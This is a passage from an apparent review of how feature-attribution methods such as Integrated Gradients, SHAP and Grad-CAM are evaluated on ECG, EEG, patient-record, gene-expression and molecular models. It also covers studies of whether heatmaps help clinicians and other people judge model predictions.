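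For CTCF, recovery was good but the deletion score was uninformative, which is a fault in the score. Random letters would be a better replacement than N for CTCF, where they lower the output to 0.303, but a worse one for TBP, where they raise it to 0.983. No single replacement suits all five factors, so researchers should run the network on a fully replaced sequence for each factor before computing deletion curves.

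Other failures come from the attribution methods themselves. In silico mutagenesis misses redundant motifs even when the network uses them, and uncorrected gradients include an arbitrary number that has no effect on any prediction. The low agreement between the five methods also can't come from the networks, because each comparison used the same trained network. The methods may disagree partly because they measure different things, and repeating the benchmark with one stated baseline for IG and DeepLIFT would show how much this matters.

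## Biosignals, patient records, gene expression and molecules

Heart and brain signals, hospital records, gene expression and drug molecules often have no visible region to compare an attribution with. A radiologist can outline a tumour and a laboratory can map a binding site, but nobody can outline depression on a recording of brain activity. It is also unclear what it would mean for a feature in these kinds of data to be absent.

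### A flat line on a heart recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. Each beat has a small bump (the P-wave), a tall spike (the QRS complex, which peaks at the R-peak) and a broader bump (the T-wave). Between them, the trace stays close to zero. A baseline of zero is a flat line, which in a real patient means either a loose cable or a heart that has stopped. A flat line is strong evidence of disease if the training data included cardiac arrests; otherwise, the network's output for it may mean little.

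Zero is also a poor baseline within a single beat. In atrioventricular block, the electrical signal reaches the lower chambers of the heart late, so the mostly flat stretch before the spike lasts too long. Much of the evidence for the block is in points near zero, and Integrated Gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives those points almost no attribution.

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, tested 13 gradient-based methods on ECGs. They trained four networks on a public set of 21,799 recordings, one for each of four conditions, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Medical guidelines specify which part of the beat doctors should examine for each condition:

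- Atrioventricular block: the interval from the P-wave to the spike.
- Ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle): the ST segment, between the spike and the T-wave.
- Right and left bundle branch block: the shape of the spike itself.

Two cardiologists marked these parts on a standard beat. Gumpfer and colleagues then measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside the marked part, over all correctly detected cases. They rescaled the result so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column of the table gives the average rank correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of the signal.

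| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Correlation with signal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 | 0.07 |
| IG | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 | 0.69 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 | 0.32 |
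| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 | 0.67 |
| The signal itself | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 | 1.00 |

IG was nearly perfect on one condition and worse than chance on two others. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. The methods that multiply by the signal did well where the evidence was a tall spike, but mostly did badly where it was a low, flat segment. SIGN replaces the signal's value in that product with its sign, which removes the effect of height.

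A test on only one kind of condition would not have shown this. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which SHAP and LIME agreed strongly with the features cardiologists use for conduction abnormalities. Every method in the table also beats chance on bundle branch blocks, which are conduction abnormalities.

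Gumpfer and colleagues point out that LRP-ε puts 4.6% of its attribution in the ST segment, while the SIGN version puts 63.8% there for the same network and recordings. They argue that one network can't account for both figures. That would be decisive if both methods measured contributions against the same reference, but a correct attribution can change with the reference. Suppose a network's score is the height of the R-peak plus five times the height of the ST segment, in millivolts, and a patient has 1.2 and 0.15. Compared with a flat line, the R-peak contributes 1.2 and the ST segment 0.75. Compared with a healthy beat of 1.1 and 0, which is the comparison a doctor looking for ischaemia wants, they contribute 0.1 and 0.75.

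They also suggest that gradient times input has a better worst case than IG because it subtracts no baseline. But gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, so if IG's baseline was also zero, the difference must come from the gradients along IG's path.

The marked regions are surprisingly wide. A random map had 38% of its attribution in the ischaemia region, although the ST segment usually takes up less than a fifth of a beat. The raw signal had 35% of its positive height there, which is odd for a segment close to zero, so the region may include part of the T-wave. Gumpfer and colleagues moved the boundaries and found that small shifts left the ranking broadly unchanged, and that LRP-ε with SIGN had the best worst-case result for every boundary tried.

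They state that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. An ECG would allow a realistic test of the networks, because one can redraw a raised ST segment at its normal level and leave the rest of the beat unchanged. If the ischaemia score barely fell, the low attributions to that segment could be correct.

### Planted patterns in time series

Many researchers plant patterns in artificial signals instead. A 2023 evaluation by Turbé and colleagues is often cited. In *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) write that the evaluation found substantial differences between attribution methods and pitfalls in the usual ways of testing them.

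*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) uses a synthetic task modelled on that work. Each series has 500 time steps and consists of slow sine waves with two faster bursts of 100 steps added at random positions. The class depends on whether the two bursts' frequencies add up to more than 60. The positions of the bursts are known, but frequency is a property of several time steps together. An oscillating signal also repeatedly crosses zero, so IG with a zero baseline assigns almost no attribution to some points in the middle of a burst. A score that counts every point in the burst as relevant will treat these low attributions as errors.

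Another problem with removal tests on signals is that their results differ systematically between classes, according to findings Baer cites. A flat replacement could cause this if it resembles one of the classes. Flattening parts of an ECG might shift one network's prediction toward normal and another's toward disease, regardless of which parts the attribution ranked highest.

Because attribution methods can give different results, Wang and colleagues used two, IG and Gradient SHAP. Their network uses measurements of blood oxygen in the brains of 169 people to distinguish between schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and good health. The researchers have more confidence in a brain region if both methods highlight it. But the two methods are closely related, so agreement with a method that doesn't use gradients would be stronger evidence.

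### Two baselines for brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and researchers have not agreed on an EEG pattern that identifies depression. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a convolutional network to distinguish 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people, using two-second windows from 19 electrodes. The network's accuracy on people outside the training set averaged 91% over five splits of the data.

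They describe running IG on 4,000 true-positive windows with two baselines. One was zero, which they interpret as the complete absence of a signal. The other was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, meant to keep the general statistics of an EEG while destroying its patterns in time. The noise may keep less of those statistics than they intended, because they had filtered the recordings to remove frequencies above 40 hertz, while independent noise at 200 samples per second has its power spread evenly up to 100 hertz. About 60% of the noise's power would then be above 40 hertz, where the training data have almost none.

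The ranking of electrodes stayed much the same when the baseline changed. However, according to the methods section, the study compared zero with noise, while according to the results section, it compared zero with a baseline specific to each person. The reported stability may therefore come from a comparison that did not include noise.

The test would also have been easy to pass, because Šarčević and Frid averaged the absolute values of the attributions over time, people and data splits, which left one number per electrode. In a linear model with standardised signals, the attribution at one time step is w × x with a zero baseline and w × (x − n) with noise n as the baseline. Because x and n have the same variance, x − n is typically √2 (about 1.4) times as large as x. Every electrode's average rises by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same even if the attributions at individual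 moments change completely. The attributions over time were unstable across people and data splits, which is why the study concentrates on averages.

They also compared five methods by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. IG and Grad-CAM reached 0.93, which means their rankings order only about 6 of the 171 pairs of electrodes differently. But Grad-CAM can't rank electrodes precisely, and Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input. If the Grad-CAM ranking came from gradient times input, the strongest agreement in the study is between IG and a method very similar to it.

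DeepSHAP agreed much less with the other methods, at 0.36 to 0.44. The study attributes this to the Shapley approach, but DeepSHAP also used 40 training windows as its baselines. Running IG with those same windows would show how much of the gap comes from the baseline. DeepSHAP's attributions also had the lowest Gini coefficient, which means they were the most evenly spread, but the study interprets it as meaning they were the most concentrated.

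All the methods could be faithful to the network without revealing anything about depression. The healthy group took no psychiatric medication, but the criteria for patients didn't exclude it. The male patients were also nine years older on average than the healthy men. A network could have partly learned to detect medication or age, and the same electrodes might then rank highest.

### Patient records and tests nobody ordered

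A value can be missing from a hospital record because nobody measured it. Software usually fills the gap before the record reaches the model, and the attribution method then scores the filled-in number.

Suppose a model adds 0.5 × lactate to a patient's risk score. Doctors mostly order a lactate test for people who look very ill, so the tested patients average 3 millimoles per litre, and the software fills in 3 for everyone else. If the baseline is a healthy person's lactate, about 1, then a patient with a sprained ankle and no lactate test gets an attribution of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 for lactate. This attribution is faithful to the model, which did receive a 3. But a doctor who reads that lactate raised the risk will look for a test result that doesn't exist.

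Using the average of the tested patients as the baseline makes this attribution zero, but it compares everyone with very ill people. Developers can instead add a column that records whether anyone ordered the test. A high attribution for that column would mostly reflect the doctor's suspicion, which may predict the outcome well without causing it. The two columns also depend on each other, so a baseline that changes only one can produce an untested patient with a lactate of 4.

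Correlated measurements cause a similar problem, because replacing only one of them can produce a combination of values that no patient could have. Blood pressure, for example, consists of a higher and a lower number. Replacing both together and giving them one joint attribution avoids this problem, but can't show which number mattered more.

Attributions for patient records are usually checked against known risk factors, which describe the disease rather than the model. Agreement is easy to achieve because age is near the top of almost any list of risks. A fair test would also score a ranking that ignores the model and uses only each feature's correlation with the outcome. Disagreement is hard to interpret because a model can learn associations that differ from the known risk factors. If people who take blood pressure tablets have more heart attacks because they were already at risk, a model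 may predict a higher risk for people who take them, and a faithful attribution will reflect that.

Ground truth about a model is easier to obtain when the model is simple, like the linear model of diabetes patients in which seven features had zero weights. The baseline comparison by Haug and colleagues included no hospital records, so it doesn't show how to treat tests that were never ordered.

### Genes that rise and fall together

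Gene expression measures how active each gene is in a tissue sample. A value of zero may mean the gene is switched off or the measurement missed it. After standardisation, zero means average activity. A sample with zero activity for every gene would not come from living tissue.

In *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers*, Tripathy, Frohock and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain tissue. They had gene expression for 564 samples and protein levels for 287, but both for only 228. Their networks used 16 sets of genes and proteins that earlier research had associated with the disease, along with known relationships between them. Of the twenty genes and proteins that IG ranked highest, nine were well-known markers of the disease and eleven were new.

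Finding nine known markers among twenty is hard to interpret without knowing how many would appear by chance. The networks only received genes and proteins from sets already associated with the disease, so even a random list would include some known markers. If 30% of the candidates were known markers, a random list of twenty would contain six on average, and about one in nine such lists would contain nine or more. The ranking doesn't show whether each of the other eleven is a discovery or a mistake.

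The networks' accuracy also limits what their attributions can reveal. With gene expression alone, accuracy averaged 78% in the brain region used for training. There were 1.95 patients for every healthy person, so a model that always predicted Alzheimer's disease would be right 66% of the time. Tripathy and colleagues also tested the networks on other brain regions and two other collections of brains, where average accuracy ranged from 69% to 84%, which shows that some of what the networks learned transfers. The ranking could be tested similarly by training new networks on another collection and counting how many of the top twenty recur.

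#### Why equally good models disagree

Two genes can carry the same information, like the body temperature that a hospital stored twice. If genes A and B always have the same activity, one model may rely on A and another, equally accurate model on B. IG will correctly rank A first for the first model and B first for the second.

Averaging attributions over many models reduces this instability. If each training run picks A or B with equal probability, A's share of the credit is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over M independent runs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5 / √M. The 25 models that Caraker and colleagues recommend as a minimum would reduce it to 0.1, so A's average share would usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Because IG is linear, averaging its attributions over several models with the same baseline gives exactly the attributions of an ensemble that averages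 their outputs.

Averaging attributions across training runs doesn't show which gene matters biologically. If gene A causes the disease and gene B only follows A, each still gets half the attribution. If B's measurements are less noisy, most of the trained models may rely on B, and the average will be stable but misleading.

Averaging attributions over several models can also push important genes down the list. Suppose ten genes share one signal with a total effect of 1, while an unrelated gene has an effect of 0.3. In a single model that relies on one of the ten, that gene ranks first. After averaging, each of the ten gets about 0.1, and the unrelated gene ranks first. Adding up the attributions within each group of correlated genes avoids this, and a laboratory could then switch off the genes in the group one by one.

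### Molecules with a known rule

Chemists often use graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass information between neighbouring atoms. Setting an atom's features to zero produces an atom of no element, still attached to its neighbours. A trained network may respond unpredictably to such an atom.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, wrote 14 networks by hand in which zero really does mean absent. Each detects one small chemical group, or motif, in real molecules. The message from atom i to atom j is

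message = ReLU(xᵢ W₁) × ReLU(xⱼ W₂) × ReLU(eᵢⱼ W₃)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the atoms' features, eᵢⱼ is the type of bond, the Ws are weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If an atom's features are all zero, so is every message to or from it. The networks add no positive constants afterwards, so the result is the same as if the atom had never been there.

Each network classified more than five million molecules from a public database without error. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions that differ only in the final step. One outputs the highest value at any atom. The other works like a logical OR, and its output stays at 1 once it detects the motif. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking the motif's atoms above the others, where 0.5 is chance.

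| Method | Highest value | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Gradients fall from nearly perfect to useless, although both versions detect the same motif. This is another case of saturation, because the logical OR's output has levelled off at 1. GNNExplainer, which was designed for graph networks, performs close to chance in both versions.

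IG does worse in the first version partly because a molecule can contain several copies of a motif, and IG attributes the output to only one of them. Matuszek and colleagues count this as an error, but if the output is the highest value, the strongest copy alone determines it, so giving the other copies no attribution may be faithful.

With the logical OR, IG ranked every test molecule's atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 networks. In one of its failures, a carbon atom outside the motif ranked above part of the motif, although fading that carbon in or out of the complete molecule never changed the prediction. This happened because IG's path from zero fades in all the atoms at once. Near the point where the network starts to detect the motif, the carbon slightly strengthens the signal, so IG gives it some credit. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the carbon does affect the output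 for partly faded molecules, though these are of no interest to chemists.

Matuszek and colleagues then extended one network with layers that only pass information along. Its predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but IG's ranking was perfect for only 7.6% of the molecules. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a high average can hide small errors in most of the explanations.

They warn against using the benchmark to name the best method, since trained networks may behave differently. The motifs also contain no rings, which excludes about two thirds of the patterns in the list they drew from. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) instead tests methods on trained networks, with labels that follow known chemical rules. Gradient-based methods did best on an example molecule containing the relevant pattern, while SubgraphX and another method did best on one without it. However, the networks may have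 learned something other than the rule.

### Pairs of similar molecules

Chemists call two molecules an activity cliff when they differ only slightly in structure but greatly in effect. Such pairs seem to offer ideal ground truth for testing attributions, because the atoms that differ must be responsible for the change in effect.

*Multi-scale Graph Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) uses such pairs to check which atoms its own model attends to. The two molecules in a pair must differ greatly in potency and reach 0.9 on at least one of three similarity measures. Software then finds the largest structure they share and marks the remaining atoms as different. If that search fails, it marks every atom, so any attribution would get a perfect score on that pair if the score were the share of attribution on marked atoms.

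The main difficulty is that the network may miss the difference in potency between two similar molecules. Kim and Kang (2025) found in *GraphCliff* that ordinary graph networks give such molecules nearly identical internal representations. Suppose one compound works at a concentration a hundred times lower than the other, but the network predicts the same potency for both. A faithful attribution method then has no difference in prediction to explain, and a benchmark that expects it to highlight the changed atoms will penalize it for the network's mistake. Researchers should therefore score attributions only on pairs whose difference in potency the network predicts correctly.

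Using one molecule as the baseline for the other would make the test too easy for IG. The shared atoms have the same features in both molecules, so IG would give them zero attribution whatever the network had learned, as it does for healthy pixels when the baseline is a perfect counterfactual.

### Ground truth and instability compared

| Data | What "absent" may mean | Best ground truth in these studies | Main source of unstable or conflicting attributions |
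|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Flat line, loose cable or stopped heart | Guidelines, which describe the disease | The attribution method |
| EEG | Flat line or noise | None for depression | The method or its baseline, and possibly the training data |
| Patient records | Not measured, normal or average | Known weights in simple models | Filled-in values and correlated features |
| Gene expression | Switched off, undetected or average | Known disease genes, which form an incomplete list | The model, when genes are correlated |
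| Molecules | Atom removed or of no element | Handwritten networks, which describe the model | The network's construction, even when its rule is the same |

Molecules have the strongest ground truth because researchers can write an exact chemical rule into a network and run the network on real compounds. Gene expression has some of the weakest ground truth, and its instability would remain even with a perfect attribution method.

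No method did best across these kinds of data. IG was nearly perfect on one version of the molecular networks and worse than chance on two of the four heart conditions. Shapley sampling was more consistent on molecules, but the ECG study didn't include it, and the molecular test didn't include the SIGN methods that did best on ECGs. The two studies also measure different things, so IG's poor ECG scores don't prove that it misdescribed the ECG networks. An ECG network written by hand to measure only the height of the ST segment would test this directly, since its rule would be known and the recordings would be real.

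## Whether attributions help people judge predictions

Almost all the tests so far score attributions without asking anyone to use them. But a doctor who knows nothing about the training data may ignore a faithful heatmap that highlights the hospital's printed mark. She may also accept a wrong prediction because an unfaithful heatmap highlights the lungs.

Studies with people measure accuracy (the share of people's decisions that are correct), trust (often how confident people say they are) or error detection (the share of wrong predictions that people reject). One of these measures can rise while another falls.

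| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions the doctor accepts, of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong predictions the doctor rejects, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82 |

The doctor's accuracy stays the same, but she catches 20% of the classifier's errors, down from 50%. She would probably also feel more confident, since she now disagrees with the classifier 6 times instead of 18.

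### Clinicians shown a biased model

The best-known trial of error detection is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without a model, 73.0% of diagnoses were correct. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

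| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. But clinicians who saw heatmaps still did worse than with no model, by 4.9 points even at the favourable end of the confidence interval (last cell of the table).

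The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps should have been easy to distrust, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The highlighted bones apparently didn't alert them to the bias, whereas the word "Posting" revealed a bad text classifier in the newsgroup example.

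### Later studies with clinicians

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on example images or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

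Interviews show why studies need to measure opinions and decisions separately. A radiologist in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that heatmaps boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". The clinicians in the biased-model trial could have said the same, so his remark is evidence of trust but not of better decisions.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the clearer positive results. The study compared the accuracy of 76 dermatologists when they saw only AI predictions with their accuracy when they also saw explanations. Their average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (P = 0.013). Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and didn't change for 22. This is the right comparison because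 both conditions included the prediction. But the explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so ordinary heatmaps may not produce the same gain. If the phase with explanations always came second, practice may also explain part of the improvement.

Some larger reported gains come from weaker comparisons. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. They had already seen every image before the second reading, and the heatmap also showed them where the model suspected cancer. The study had no condition in which readers saw the prediction without the heatmap, so it couldn't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the model. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed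 and accuracy* included that condition, but its six readers included three of its authors.

In a much larger experiment, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*) randomly assigned 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved performance. But the participants were lay people reading text, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists reading scans.

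### Eight Shapley versions compared

The audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is unusual because it kept the screen the same and changed only how the attributions were computed. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear.

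The versions differ in what replaces an absent feature. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds are 1.5 times as high. Accuracy and confidence are relative to the control, but clarity is relative to the average explanation because the control had no explanation to rate.

| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
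| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from another record | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from records similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
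| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with another prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the attributions reliably changed people's accuracy, but the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions clearly raised their confidence. People found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it combines features in ways that may match no real person.

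The accuracy result is less conclusive than the audit suggests. The standard error for the mean baseline is 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 1.55. For someone who is right 75% of the time without an explanation, that means an accuracy between 68% and 82% with one. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on the dermatologists.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of possible automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The risk is real, but this finding is only indirect evidence of it. A direct test would count how often people accept wrong predictions with and without the explanation.

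### Whether standard scores predict usefulness

The audit also tested whether standard scores for attributions predict what people think of them. None of the scores, including deletion and insertion, was positively associated with clarity or confidence. The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight versions and the worst clarity rating. Attributions concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

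One reason may be that participants saw only four features, while the scores covered all of them, up to 54 in the fraud data. Two explanations could therefore look the same on screen but get different scores. The audit also didn't test whether the scores predict accuracy, which differed little between versions anyway.

An earlier experiment did relate scores to accuracy. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw an explanation, either one heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a separate network that marks whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. The classifier mislabeled many of the images, including some that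 had been altered to cause errors.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence. People who used it to judge dog-breed predictions did significantly worse than people without an explanation. On everyday images, Grad-CAM was about as useful as a heatmap that ignored the classifier.

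Results for heatmaps were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday images, accuracy was then 80.8% for the classifier alone with a confidence cutoff, 84.8% for people who saw its confidence, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heatmap. But the heatmap that did not use the classifier gave a similar gain, so much of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object.

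Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy on each image with the heatmap's overlap with the object and its hit rate in the pointing game. The highest correlation was 0.22, for the overlap of Grad-CAM heatmaps on everyday images, and most were close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, and noise in the accuracy figures pushes correlations towards zero. The calculation also used only images that the classifier got right, so it didn't test whether the scores predict how well a heatmap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes.

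### Heatmaps as warnings at a new hospital

Software could also check heatmaps automatically and warn doctors about doubtful predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* with a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained both models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for every finding on every X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

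Their statistic, anatomical enrichment, measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest region / share of the image inside the chest region

A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. The study compared enrichment with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for flagging a finding. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from false alarms, using Grad-CAM maps. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

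| Site | Confidence, convolutional | Enrichment, convolutional | Confidence, transformer | Enrichment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Confidence was a modest warning signal everywhere, and enrichment was nearly useless except for the convolutional network in Hanoi. If doctors there had kept only the more confident half of that network's flags, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it only to 50%.

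Chapagai and colleagues also used the NIH data to fit an error detector that combined confidence with the model's consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image. Adding enrichment did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site, and the confidence intervals exclude gains above 0.011. In Hanoi, it lowered the detector's AUROC for the convolutional network from 0.669 to 0.646, because the detector was fitted to data in which predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi they were more often right.

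The reversal probably has more to do with which diseases were common at each hospital than with the heatmaps. Infiltrations, hazy areas in the lung, had less concentrated maps than enlarged hearts at both hospitals. The network flagged 195 infiltrations in Hanoi, but only 58 of the X-rays there showed one, so at least 137 of the flags were wrong. At NIH, infiltrations were the most common finding. Low enrichment could therefore go with false alarms in Hanoi even if it didn't help separate wrong infiltration flags from correct ones. Within single findings, the typical AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

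Enrichment is also a crude check. The evidence for a false alarm about the lungs is usually in the chest too, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1. A radiologist can judge whether the highlighted patch resembles disease, which enrichment doesn't measure. The study had no human readers, so its result is evidence against one automatic check and doesn't show what radiologists could do with the same maps.

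Heatmaps of flagged findings also can't help people notice findings that a model fails to flag. At Stanford, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that the convolutional network detected fell from 42% to under 1%. The network still ranked X-rays with oedema well above most others, but the threshold chosen at NIH was too high for Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on local cases.

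### Which baseline serves users

Only the Shapley audit compared baselines. Accuracy was almost the same with the zero and mean baselines, with wide uncertainty for both. Clarity was much worse with the zero baseline. People took about 16% longer over a typical decision with the zero baseline than with no explanation, and 3% longer with the mean baseline. The difference in confidence between the two could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used numerical features as provided, so the zero baseline presumably compared people with someone aged zero, which may be why its explanations were confusing.

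The image studies don't show which baseline to use. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful, and Grad-CAM has no baseline. Chapagai and colleagues used the same 50 NIH X-rays as SHAP baselines at every site, so some of the attribution in Hanoi may reflect differences between the NIH and Hanoi images. They didn't repeat the analysis with local X-rays as baselines.

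A trial of baselines could use cases like the clinic's patient, whose glucose has an attribution of −0.25 relative to the average patient and 0.05 relative to the healthy volunteers. Researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one baseline, name it on the screen for half of the doctors, and ask whether more glucose would raise or lower the risk score. The share who wrongly answer "lower" would show how often doctors are misled by a correct attribution, and comparing the two halves would show whether naming the baseline is enough to prevent the mistake.
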